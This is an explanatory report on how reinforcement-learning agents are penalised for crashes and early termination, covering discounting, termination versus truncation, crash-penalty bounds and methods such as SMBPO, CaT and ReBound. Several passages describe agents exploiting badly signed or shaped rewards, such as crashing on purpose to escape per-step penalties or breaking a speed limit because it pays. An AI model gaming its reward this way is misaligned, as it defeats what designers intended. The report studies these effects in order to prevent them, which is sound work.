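# Penalising early termination and past failure states in reinforcement learning

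## How a reinforcement learning agent experiences a crash

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, tries actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, and after each action receives a number that scores the result. Over many thousands of attempts, it shifts towards the actions that brought higher scores. Engineers use the method to train controllers for cars, drones and walking robots. In some attempts, the car hits something or the robot falls over, and the simulator then stops the attempt and starts a new one.

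By default, an agent receives very little information from a crash, which limits what it can learn. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to reach goals without falling or entering forbidden regions, and they call the end of a failed run a one-bit failure signal. The signal shows only whether the run ended in failure, not how bad the crash was or which action led to it. Designers have found several ways to help agents learn more from crashes, from subtracting points when one happens to training a second model to recognise danger, and all of them build on a small set of definitions.

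### States, rewards and returns

At each time step the environment is in a state s. For a car, the state might include its position, its speed and the distance to whatever is in front of it. The agent picks an action a, such as braking. The environment then moves to a next state s′ and produces a reward r, which is a single number. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns to each state an action or a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run from a start state to an end.

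A single reward does not show how good the latest action was. As Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, it may be the consequence of a whole series of earlier actions. The agent therefore tries to maximise the return, which adds up all the rewards from now on and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. According to Murphy (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview of the field, it keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours rewards that come soon. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away.

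Murphy also interprets discounting as assuming that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore plans as if it had about 100 steps left, and anything far beyond that horizon has little effect on its decisions. A loss 500 steps ahead, for example, enters the current return at less than a hundredth of its size.

### Learning from one step

Many of the methods for handling crashes are modifications of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates a Q-function. Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew this function exactly would need nothing else, since it could pick the action with the highest Q in every state. In practice it starts from a guess and corrects the guess after every step:

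Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the step size η (eta) sets how far each correction goes. The first two terms in the bracket form the target, the value towards which the old estimate moves. In that target, only r is observed, and the rest is the agent's current estimate for the next state. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

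When the car crashes, the episode ends at s′ and no further reward can follow. The program therefore drops the bootstrapped term from the target and moves its estimate for the last action towards r alone. The plain algorithm does not mark a crash in any other way.

The outcome of an episode also affects the values of earlier states slowly. Murphy works through an example with three cells in a row, where the agent earns 1 for stepping out at the far end and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. After the first episode, only the last cell has a value, which is 1. The effect then moves back one cell per episode, giving the middle cell a value of 0.9 after the second episode and the first cell 0.81 after the third.

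A table with one entry for each pair of state and action works for three cells, but camera images and continuous speeds have too many possible values. Designers therefore replace the table with a neural network that computes an approximate Q from the state. The best-known version is the deep Q-network (DQN), which in 2015 learned to beat human players at a number of Atari video games. DQN stores past steps in a replay buffer, recording the state, action, reward and next state for each, and trains on random batches of them. Murphy explains that this lets the agent use each step more than once and avoids batches of neighbouring moments that all look alike. However, the buffer usually has a fixed size, so new steps replace old ones.

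### Termination and truncation

An episode can also end because it reaches a step limit, however the agent drove. Simulators usually set such a limit, partly to stop an agent from circling forever and partly to give it experience of many different starts. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), the paper on a widely used software library for reinforcement learning environments, calls this truncation. It uses termination for episodes that end because the agent has reached a particular state, such as a crash or its goal. In this report, early termination means termination by failure before the step limit.

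The distinction decides what goes into the target. After a termination the future is worth 0. After a truncation the car could have kept going and kept earning, so the target retains the estimate for the next state:

- target = r, if the episode terminated
- target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′), in every other case, time limits included

If a programmer treats the time limit as an ordinary ending, a car that has driven faultlessly for 1,000 steps gets the same target as one that has just hit a wall. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because a better driver reaches the time limit more often. Pardo and colleagues observed this in simulated walking robots. Agents trained this way, with no information about the time remaining, often kept pace early in training with agents that received the remaining time as an input, but then levelled off while the others kept improving.

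They also tested the corrected target on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. With training episodes of only 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. When the task was to travel as far as possible before a known deadline, the robot learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall. Both behaviours are correct, but for different problems. Towers and colleagues make the same point with a race of a fixed number of laps. If the finish is treated as a termination, the agent is not penalised for heading towards a crash just past the line. If it is treated as a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race would continue, which makes it somewhat slower but makes the last lap safer.

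For years much published code got this wrong. Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, returned a single flag, "done", for both cases. In July 2022 its maintainers checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial", and only one handled the two endings correctly, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. The library has since returned a separate flag for each. An experiment on crash penalties that confuses the two endings penalises survival as well as failure, and some older results may have this flaw.

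### Failure, danger and irrecoverable states

A failure state is one that the designer counts as a crash or other failure. It is usually easy to specify, such as a car touching a pedestrian or a robot's head touching the ground. But a crash can become unavoidable before the agent reaches a failure state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with two cars approaching a pedestrian. One is going too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes at once, while the other still has room to slow down.

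The faster car is in what Thomas and colleagues call an irrecoverable state, which is not itself a failure but from which every possible sequence of actions ends in failure. A designer can list the failure states in advance, but listing the irrecoverable ones would require exact knowledge of how the car moves, which Thomas and colleagues do not assume anyone has. They assume only that failure follows within some fixed number of steps after the agent enters such a state. The time the car needs to brake to a standstill limits how far ahead it must look.

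*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines the same boundary in terms of the safe states. It uses the viability kernel, a control theory term for the set of all states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever. A car that leaves this set will crash within a finite time whatever it does.

A danger state is a looser notion than an irrecoverable state, because a crash could come soon but need not come at all. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, define it as a state from which a failure state lies within a small number of steps, chosen by the designer. The idea makes sense because physical systems change gradually. As they put it, "A car cannot be parked this second, underwater one second later."

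Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and a time step lasts a tenth of a second. The car needs 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps, to stop, and covers 25 metres in that time. If a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead, the state is irrecoverable, and even with full braking the car hits the pedestrian about 14 steps later. At 40 metres the car can still stop in time, but without braking it will hit the pedestrian in 20 steps. A designer who sets the threshold at 30 steps would count that as a danger state. At 200 metres the state is neither irrecoverable nor a danger state.

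Lipton and colleagues' definition requires that the best policy rarely or never enter danger states. This condition holds for a robot that can keep well away from a cliff edge, but it looks doubtful for a car on a two-lane road, where even a careful driver spends whole journeys one turn of the wheel away from oncoming traffic.

### The running example

One small problem is enough to compare most of the methods. A car earns a reward of 1 for every step on which it drives, and the discount factor is 0.99. At the start it has two options:

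- **Stop for good.** The car parks and earns 0 on every step from then on.
- **Drive on.** The car earns 1 on each of the next n steps and then crashes, which terminates the episode.

The designer wants the car to stop. The number n is fixed, and the reader knows it, but the agent initially does not. Steps 0 to n − 1 each give a reward of 1 and the crash comes at step n, so any crash penalty has weight γⁿ in the return. The environment is deterministic, and the car cannot slow down and carry on. A real car could, but leaving out that option keeps the arithmetic short enough to do by hand.

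### Why crashes are hard to learn from

Failures become rarer as training succeeds. An agent crashes constantly early in training, but a policy that has improved to one crash per thousand steps provides few crashes to learn from. If the training program draws a random batch of 32 steps from that policy's experience, the batch contains a crash only about 3 times in 100. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes this effect in four-legged robots. As the robot walks better, the data for a model meant to predict falls increasingly consists of examples in which nothing goes wrong.

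The cause of a crash also tends to occur some time before the crash itself. Ju and colleagues mention a slight scuff of the foot, or a poor recovery step, that does no visible harm at the time but leaves the robot unable to recover several steps later. Working out which earlier action caused the crash is an example of credit assignment, the problem of tracing an outcome to the decisions that led to it.

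In principle, the Q-learning update solves this on its own. Every action from an irrecoverable state leads to the crash, so the maximum in the target is low, and the update passes that low value back to the previous step. The low value stops spreading at the last state where braking would still have worked, because braking keeps the maximum there high. The action that took the car from that state into an irrecoverable one therefore gets a low value.

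The low value of a crash takes time to reach earlier states. With the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, even a car that brakes fully has about 14 steps of low value to pass back. If the agent updates after each step, as in Murphy's example, the value moves back one step per episode. The agent must also learn that the other actions fail. An action it has never tried keeps its initial estimate, and if that estimate is high, the maximum over actions stays high and the low value doesn't reach any earlier state.

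Finally, an agent that uses a neural network can forget past crashes. A table keeps its entry for a crash until the agent visits that state again, but a network adjusts all its estimates together to fit its current training data. Lipton and colleagues found that DQN agents started repeating old crashes once those had almost disappeared from their training data.

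## When the end of the episode is the only punishment

Ending the episode at a crash affects what the agent learns even if the designer sets no crash penalty. Pardo and colleagues describe termination as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns 0 on every step. Whether this is a punishment depends on what the agent could have earned by continuing.

### The sign of the rewards

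In the running example the car earns 1 per step. If the crash comes after 10 steps, the return from driving on is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 9.6

Parking is worth 0, so the agent drives on and crashes. An endless road would have been worth 100, so the crash removes about 90 of that value. This loss doesn't affect the agent's choice because the agent has no way to keep that value.

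The choice changes if the car can also take a safe route that earns 0.5 per step for ever. This route is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, so the agent prefers it to the fast road, which is worth 9.6. Termination alone produces the behaviour the designer wants, but only because the crash comes early. If the fast road lasts 69 steps or more, its return exceeds 50, and the agent takes it and crashes at the end. A large enough crash penalty would fix both cases.

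Designers often penalise every step instead, so that the agent reaches its destination quickly. With a penalty of 1 per step, driving on for ever is worth −100 and a crash on the first step is worth −1, so an agent that has not yet found the destination does better to crash immediately. Even an agent that knows the way may do better to crash. If the journey takes 30 steps and arrival brings no reward, completing it is worth −26, while a crash after 10 steps is worth −9.6.

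The two versions of the problem differ only by a constant, since subtracting 2 from a reward of 1 gives −1. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of every policy by c / (1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same. If the episode ends after T steps, the constant adds c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ), which depends on T. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes, even when the designer wants the episode to end. For example, if reaching the goal terminates the episode and every step gives a positive reward, the agent may collect more reward by waiting beside the goal than by entering it.

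### Time limits treated as failures

A program that treats a time limit as a termination gives the agent wrong numbers for these comparisons. Imagine that the car on the safe route sees the same state at every step and that the simulator stops each episode after 200 steps. In one step out of 200, the mistaken target is 0.5 alone. The estimate V then settles where

V = 0.5 + 0.99 × (199/200) × V

which gives about 33 instead of 50. The fast road ends in a crash before the time limit, so its value stays correct. If that road lasts between 41 and 68 steps, an agent with correct targets takes the safe route, while an agent with the mistaken ones prefers the crash.

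When every step carries a penalty, the same mistake makes states look better than they are, because the estimate leaves out penalties still to come. Pardo and colleagues studied this on a grid where each step carried a penalty of 1 until the agent reached a goal, with a limit of 200 steps. Earlier researchers had found that Q-learning on this grid deteriorated quickly as the replay buffer grew. Pardo's team reproduced the result over 30 runs, then changed only the target at the time limit. Learning became much faster, and the size of the buffer had almost no effect. They argue that the places where an agent runs out of time change as its behaviour changes, so old time-outs in the buffer become misleading.

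A smaller grid had one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, with a penalty of 1 per move, and each episode stopped after three steps. The agent trained on the mistaken targets always headed for the nearer goal, even when it had too little time to reach it. With the corrected targets, it learned to head for the more valuable goal, which is the best policy when the time limit is only a feature of training.

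### When a crash ends a cost

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, tested what happens when the sign of the rewards is wrong for the task. In one task, the agent had to balance a two-part pendulum, and a fall ended the episode. In the other, it had to bring the tip of a robot arm to a target. Kobayashi ran both tasks in two physics simulators and shifted the rewards by a constant, so that they were always positive in one version and always negative in the other. For each combination and each of two learning algorithms, 12 agents with different random seeds trained for 2,000 episodes.

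The usual rule, which sets the value after termination to zero, failed on the pendulum whenever the rewards were negative. In one simulator the average return was about 36 with either algorithm, compared with 5,501 and 8,662 under positive rewards. Adding a constant to the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged only if the task never ends, although Kobayashi treats it as harmless. When the constant makes the reward for every step of balancing negative, an agent gets a higher return by falling quickly, and the agents learned to do so.

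The proposed remedy is to underestimate the value at the ending deliberately:

target = r + γV(s′) − U

V(s′) is the agent's estimate for the state in which the episode ended, and U is never negative. A crash therefore looks somewhat worse than carrying on from the same state, whatever the sign of the rewards. With γ = 0.99 and Kobayashi's setting, U is roughly one eighth of the sum of two gaps:

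- the difference between V(s′) and V(s), the values just after and just before the last step
- the difference between V(s) and r / (1 − γ), the value of earning the last reward for ever

Both gaps are small when the robot has come to rest, for example at a target, and larger when it is falling, so the deduction mainly penalises failures.

With this target, the agents balanced the pendulum under negative rewards in all four combinations of algorithm and simulator, with average returns between 6,020 and 9,125. A simpler alternative is to ignore the ending and bootstrap as usual, without subtracting U. That worked fairly well with one algorithm, which averaged 6,443 and 6,256 in the two simulators, but failed with the other, which averaged 61 and 1,117.

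The zero rule also did worse on the arm task when rewards were positive. Kobayashi suggests that the agent kept exploring instead of settling at the target. But these simulations also counted time limits as endings, so the error described above may account for part of the difference. The remedy does not always help. On a pole-balancing task that rewarded only success, one of the algorithms averaged 66 with the remedy and 135 when it ignored the ending.

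A test on a physical robot used a corrected treatment of time limits. The robot, a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar, had to swing as widely as possible with all its joints moving together. Rewards were always negative, and the episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. In three training runs per method, the robot overloaded its motors as fast as possible under the zero rule and overloaded them repeatedly when the ending was ignored. Only the agents with the deliberate underestimate learned to swing.

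Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, seems to have run into the same problem by accident. The study trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target behind two pillars that it could not see. At every step, the arm received a penalty equal to its distance to the target in metres plus 0.05, with another 0.2 added if it was in collision. Reaching the target gave a reward of 5. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and without an extra safety term the policy collapsed to a 100% collision rate during training.

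Hao reports neither the cause nor the number of those runs, but the sign of the rewards would explain the collapse. An arm that hovers 0.3 metres from its target for all 100 steps of an episode accumulates a discounted penalty of about 22, while one that hits a pillar on the fifth step accumulates about 2. Reaching the target is better than both, but an untrained arm will rarely manage it, because at least one pillar blocks every straight path.

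For the main experiments, Hao let the arm pass through the pillars and penalised it 0.2 for each step inside one. The arm learned the task, reaching the target without a collision in 92.5% of tests with pillars at the training radius of 3 centimetres. However, it passed only 9.6 millimetres from the pillars on average. When Hao increased their radius to 5.5 centimetres without retraining the arm, the rate of collision-free success fell to 9.5%.

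Adding a cost that rises as the arm comes within 8 centimetres of a pillar increased the clearance to 47.9 millimetres. The safe success rate at the largest radius was 89.4%, and the path was about 19% longer. These figures are averages over 30 training runs per version. Raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 10 helped much less, giving 17.3 millimetres of clearance and 18.0% safe success in ten runs. A near miss avoids both the collision penalty and termination, just as a wide detour does, so neither measure gives the agent a direct reason to keep its distance.

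### Terminations that enforce rules

Some researchers use termination as a general way to impose safety rules. The standard formulation is a constrained decision process, in which the agent must maximise its rewards while keeping a second total, such as the number of collisions, within a limit. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turns this into an unconstrained task. The new task is identical to the original until the agent exceeds the limit, when the episode ends and the agent receives a fixed termination reward.

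They prove that, for deterministic tasks of fixed length, the best policy in the new task is also the best policy that obeys the rule in the original, provided the termination reward is low enough. A policy that obeys the rule earns the same return in both tasks, whereas the return of every policy that breaks it includes the termination reward. If that reward is low enough, every policy that breaks the rule earns less than the best policy that obeys it. In the running example, a termination reward of 0 is too high because crashing still earns more than parking, so the guarantee depends on a crash penalty as well as on termination.

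Termination by itself speeds up learning, since the agent spends no time exploring regions that it should never enter. Sun and colleagues measure the worst-case reward an agent loses while learning. Without termination, this loss is at least |S| / (|S| − |Sc| + 1) times what the best algorithm loses with termination, where |S| is the number of states and |Sc| the number of forbidden ones. With 40 forbidden states out of 100, the ratio is about 1.6. The benefit was larger in simulated walking tasks. After the team removed the usual bonus for staying upright, agents learned to walk only when a fall ended the episode.

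However, an agent whose episodes keep ending near the start sees little of the rest of the environment. Sun and colleagues add a recurrent network, which summarises the last few steps and helps the agent generalise to places it has not visited. In a maze with lava, this version succeeded in 10 of 10 trials on an easy layout and 8 of 10 on a hard one. The best of three comparison methods succeeded in 4 and 2.

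Ending the episode at every violation becomes impractical when there are many rules. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained a four-legged robot under more than 60 constraint terms, covering matters such as joint torque, foot impacts and posture. At the start of training such a robot is always breaking some rule. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, replaces the certain ending with a probability δ that grows with the violation:

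δ = the largest value, over all constraints i, of pᵢ × min(vᵢ / mᵢ, 1)

Here vᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and pᵢ is the highest probability the designer allows for that constraint. The simulation continues, but the training program multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ.

The torque limit, for example, is 3 newton metres. If a joint applies 3.6, the largest recent excess is 1.2 and pᵢ is 0.25, then δ is 0.125. A future return of 100 falls by 12.5. The agent can reduce this loss by applying slightly less torque, whereas under an all-or-nothing rule a slightly smaller violation would bring no benefit. Chane-Sane and colleagues set pᵢ to 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for excessive foot forces. For the other limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

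On flat ground in simulation, the method earned an average total reward of 682.9 over four training runs, and the robot exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time. A more complicated algorithm for constrained learning earned 593.2, and the robot exceeded a limit 8% of the time. Two versions in which termination was certain, one modelled on Sun and colleagues' method, earned 0.

The trained policies also worked on a real robot, which crossed stairs, a slope and a high platform in 79.4% of trials on average. It crossed the stairs sideways in only 42.5% of trials and often did not try. Expressing the commanded speed as another constraint raised that figure to 85% but also made torque violations more frequent.

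The method assumes that rewards are never negative, but robot designers usually include penalties, such as one on power consumption. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, object that the factor 1 − δ shrinks these penalties along with the rewards. A power penalty of 0.6 falls to 0.45 when δ is 0.25, and to zero when δ is 1. Because power is torque times joint speed, this reduction tends to come when the robot is straining its motors and already breaking the torque limit. If the total reward is negative, multiplying it by 1 − δ brings it closer to zero, so a violation spares the robot part of the negative reward that a crash would end entirely.

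One remedy replaces every penalty with a reward for the opposite behaviour. A penalised quantity ψ, such as power, enters the reward as exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. This term is 1 when ψ is zero and shrinks towards 0 as ψ grows, so a violation can only lower the return.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues used this rule to train a four-legged robot with an arm in simulated lunar gravity. Over 5,000 test episodes, the robot exceeded the knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a policy trained without the softer constraints. Both policies used non-negative rewards, so the experiment supports using the constraints but doesn't test the reward rule, which is justified by the algebra. The first policy also exceeded the speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.58% of the time. The farthest targets were 2.5 metres away, so a robot moving at the limit needed the whole 10-second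 episode to reach them. With δ capped at 0.25, exceeding the speed limit can earn more reward than obeying it.

### Value beyond the crash

Valuing the future after a failure at 0 is too pessimistic for machines that can recover. A small car that hits a soft barrier, for example, can reverse and drive on. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car of this kind to race without human help. After each collision, a fixed controller steered it back to a drivable position, and then the learned policy resumed.

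If the target ends at the collision, it omits everything the car earns after recovering. Honda and colleagues call this loss a hidden collision penalty, because it comes on top of the penalty that the designer chose. The faster the car recovers, the larger the hidden penalty becomes. Their method, ReBound, treats the collision and the recovery as one long step:

target = r + γᴸ max Q(s_rec, a′)

In this formula, s_rec is the state after recovery and L is the number of steps until the policy takes over again. On one simulated track, recovery took 38 steps on average. In addition to the explicit penalty, a collision therefore removes roughly a third of the later value (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68), whereas an ordinary termination would remove all of it.

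The team compared three targets on three simulated tracks, with five training runs each and ten test episodes per run. Each test ended at the first collision or after 500 steps, so the car could earn nothing by recovering afterwards. The table gives the average return, then the share of test episodes that ended in a collision.

| Track | Value ends at the collision | Recovery counts as one step | ReBound |
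|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory track | 52.9 (70%) | 11.1 (100%) | 139.7 (3%) |
| Moscow Raceway | 136.3 (87%) | 84.5 (100%) | 234.8 (30%) |
| Oschersleben | 161.9 (73%) | 52.7 (100%) | 220.7 (33%) |

Surprisingly, a smaller penalty for crashing led to fewer crashes. Honda and colleagues found that with ordinary termination the true value falls almost to zero just before a collision. The network smoothed out this drop and was therefore least accurate close to the wall, where a racing car needs accuracy most. ReBound's target has only a shallow dip, which the network could fit. The middle column of the table shows that the penalty can also be too small. When the target left out the time lost in recovery, the car drove recklessly and crashed in every test.

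The improvement also depended on a second change, reward centring, which subtracts a running average from every reward to keep the estimates stable. Without it, learning past the collision gave lower returns than ordinary termination on all three tracks. With a different learning algorithm, ReBound raised the return on two tracks and lowered it on Oschersleben from 256.5 to 186.8. On the real car, ReBound reached an average speed of 2.00 metres per second, compared with 1.36 for ordinary termination, but the team trained each version only once. The method assumes that the car can recover from every collision, which would not be true of a full-size car at full speed.

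### When the method discards the lost future

Termination can also fail as a punishment because of how an algorithm uses its data. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Li and colleagues set out to correct, uses no numerical rewards. It takes a state and action from a past episode, picks a later state from the same episode and treats that later state as a goal the action helped to reach. A network learns to score these pairings of state-action and goal above random ones, and the policy chooses actions that score highly for the goal it has to reach.

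A crash removes the later states, so the program can pick goals only from the steps before the crash. The standard method gives these steps full weight, however few they are. An action that leads past the goal and into a wall can therefore score as well as one that leads to the goal and stays there. The method omits a quantity that Li and colleagues call survival mass, which is 1 − γᴸ for a future of L steps before the failure. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.096 for 10 steps and 0.87 for 200. In the running example, the return is 100 times the survival mass, so the standard method ignores the loss of return that makes termination a punishment.

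The corrected method, Safe-CRL, restores the survival mass in two places. It gives short futures less weight when the network learns its scores, and it adds the logarithm of the survival mass to each action's score. The logarithm is about −2.3 for a 10-step future and −0.1 for a 200-step one, so actions that lead to an early crash lose their advantage. A small extra network estimates the survival mass from the termination signal alone. For each past action, the program draws a random number of steps, favouring smaller numbers, and labels the action by whether the robot was still going after that many steps.

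Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks, with five training runs each and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Average time at the goal rose in all 12 tasks, though only modestly in three. A humanoid robot that had to walk to a goal without falling spent 266.4 steps there, up from 22.2, and a four-legged one spent 684.0, up from 276.8. The share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal at least once rose in seven tasks and fell in five, so part of the gain came from staying at the goal after reaching it.

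Nearly all of the improvement came from the second correction. In a separate comparison with smaller networks and three runs each, the humanoid spent 13.8 steps at the goal with neither correction and 28.3 with the reweighted learning alone. It spent 288.7 steps there with only the logarithm added to the action scores, and 297.0 with both corrections.

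## How large a crash penalty must be

A crash penalty is a fixed negative reward that the agent receives when it reaches a failure state. To change the agent's choice, it must outweigh everything the agent can gain by heading for the crash. Discounting makes this harder, because the penalty comes last and loses more of its value than the rewards before it. In the running example, a car that drives for n steps and then crashes with a penalty P has the return

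(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) − γⁿP

Parking is worth 0, so the car parks only if

P > (1/γⁿ − 1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed about 10.6 if the car crashes after 10 steps and about 173 if it crashes after 100. Without discounting, the thresholds would be 10 and 100, the total reward the car earns before it crashes. The table gives the thresholds for other discount factors.

| Steps before the crash | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
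|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 | about 376,000 | 173 | 105 |
| 500 | about 8 × 10²³ | about 15,100 | 649 |

A crash 100 steps away is far beyond the effective horizon of an agent with γ = 0.9, so only an extremely large penalty can affect its decision.

### A bound for every state

In a real task the designer does not know n, and there are far more than two options. Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty that works in every state of a deterministic task. It depends on the discount factor, the largest and smallest possible rewards (r_max and r_min), and H, the maximum number of steps between an action that makes a crash unavoidable and the crash itself.

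They treat failure as an absorbing state in which the agent pays C on every step for ever. The proof compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one:

- After an unsafe action, the agent earns at most r_max for H steps and then pays C for ever, which is worth [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ). An earlier crash is worth less.
- After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure for ever, which is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ).

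Every safe action is better than every unsafe one if the first value is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

A penalty of C at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of C / (1 − γ) on arrival. In the running example, r_max is 1 and r_min is 0, so C must exceed 0.106 for H = 10 and 1.73 for H = 100. The equivalent single penalties, 10.6 and 173, match the direct calculation because parking gives the minimum reward forever and driving gives the maximum until the crash.

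In most tasks the bound is higher than necessary. If the car can take a safe route that earns 0.5 per step, as in the earlier comparison, a penalty of about 37 is enough to keep it off a fast road where it would crash after 100 steps.

The bound also rises when the designer penalises each time step instead of rewarding progress. If the rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the single penalty for H = 10 rises from 10.6 to 110.6. The extra 100 cancels the benefit of crashing to avoid a reward of −1 per step for ever.

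### Learning from imagined crashes

To use the bound, an agent must learn which actions lead to a crash. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), learns this partly from simulated experience. After each episode, it retrains a group of neural networks that predict the next state and reward, and recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards so far. It then picks states from past experience and uses the networks to simulate 10 steps from each under the current policy.

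The agent trains on one-tenth real steps and nine-tenths imagined ones. When a step of either kind ends in a failure state, the target uses −C / (1 − γ) as that state's value. The agent can therefore learn to avoid a fall that has happened only in its own predictions.

Thomas and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a more pessimistic version, in which the model returns a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the target uses the worst of them. If at least one action has a value of r_min / (1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest value is safe.

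The experiments averaged over the networks' predictions, because planning for the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore. The guarantee does not cover this averaging. The 10-step horizon is a guess about how quickly a robot falls once it can no longer recover. A longer horizon would allow for slower falls, but errors accumulate with every predicted step.

The team tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The cheetah failed if its head touched the ground, and the others failed if they fell over. Every failure ended the episode. The robots were rewarded for moving forwards, but did not get the usual bonus for staying upright.

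Several of the comparison methods used Lagrangian relaxation, which sets a limit on risk and adjusts the weight of a penalty during training until the agent stays within that limit. Another, Recovery RL, switches to a second policy when a learned model predicts a failure. Averaged over five training runs, SMBPO achieved similar or better returns with far fewer failures.

Some of that advantage may come from the predictive model, since an agent that practises on the model's predictions needs fewer real steps and so has fewer chances to fall. A more informative comparison is with the same kind of model-based learner without the penalty, which learned at a competitive speed but failed more often. When the team set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures but slower learning.

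### Why a larger penalty should do no harm

*Safe Value Functions* gives a more general result. Massiani and colleagues consider deterministic systems in which every state outside the viability kernel leads to failure within a bounded time. They prove that when the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the kernel and achieves as high a return as any safe policy can.

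Raising the penalty further does not change this, because it lowers only the returns of policies that fail. In the running example, parking has a return of 0 whether the penalty is 174 or a million.

The threshold is roughly (R − V) / γ^T, where R is the most a doomed agent can earn before it fails, V is the value of the worst state in the kernel, and T is the longest time to failure. Designers rarely know these quantities, but the formula shows which rewards make a large penalty necessary.

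Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated satellite that fails if it comes too close to a planet or drifts out of radio range. With γ = 0.6, they calculated the threshold for several reward functions:

- When the satellite earned a reward only for reaching a stable orbit, any positive penalty was enough.
- When it earned 1 per step for being near the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be about 111. A satellite moving too fast to be saved could still collect the reward as it passed.
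- When it paid for high speed and for using its thruster, the penalty had to be about 136, because these costs also fell on satellites that could still avoid failure.

The required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure, so it helps to penalise the earliest recognisable sign of an unavoidable crash. In the running example, ending the episode 10 steps after the fatal choice instead of 100 would reduce the required penalty from 173 to 10.6.

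The theorem describes exact solutions, which practical learning algorithms only approximate. Its proof also needs the values of safe and unsafe states to be independent, which is no longer true when one neural network estimates both. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. The racing results with ReBound fit this warning, since its milder penalty led to fewer crashes.

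### Policies that keep some randomness

Many learning algorithms reward the agent for varying its actions. Soft actor-critic, which SMBPO builds on, adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The temperature, α, sets the weight of this bonus. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), which is never zero.

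*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty can make a softmax policy with temperature α perfectly safe. If the agent has only two actions and the safe one is worth 5 more than the unsafe one, it takes the unsafe one 0.7% of the time at α = 1 and 27% of the time at α = 5. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature.

A finite penalty can still make the most likely action in every state safe. Engineers often make the trained controller always take that action, which restores the guarantee after training but not during it.

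With a sufficient penalty, the entropy bonus also tends to keep an agent away from failure states, because it rewards varied actions and fewer actions are safe near failure. The team trained a simulated hopping robot with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states such as a fall, then randomly disturbed its actions in tests. Robots trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances, but they hopped more slowly, and some learned to stand still.

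### Searching for the smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes the agent as safe as the environment allows. They study tasks without discounting in which every episode ends in either a goal or an unsafe state. Their Minmax penalty is

(r_max − r_min) × D / C

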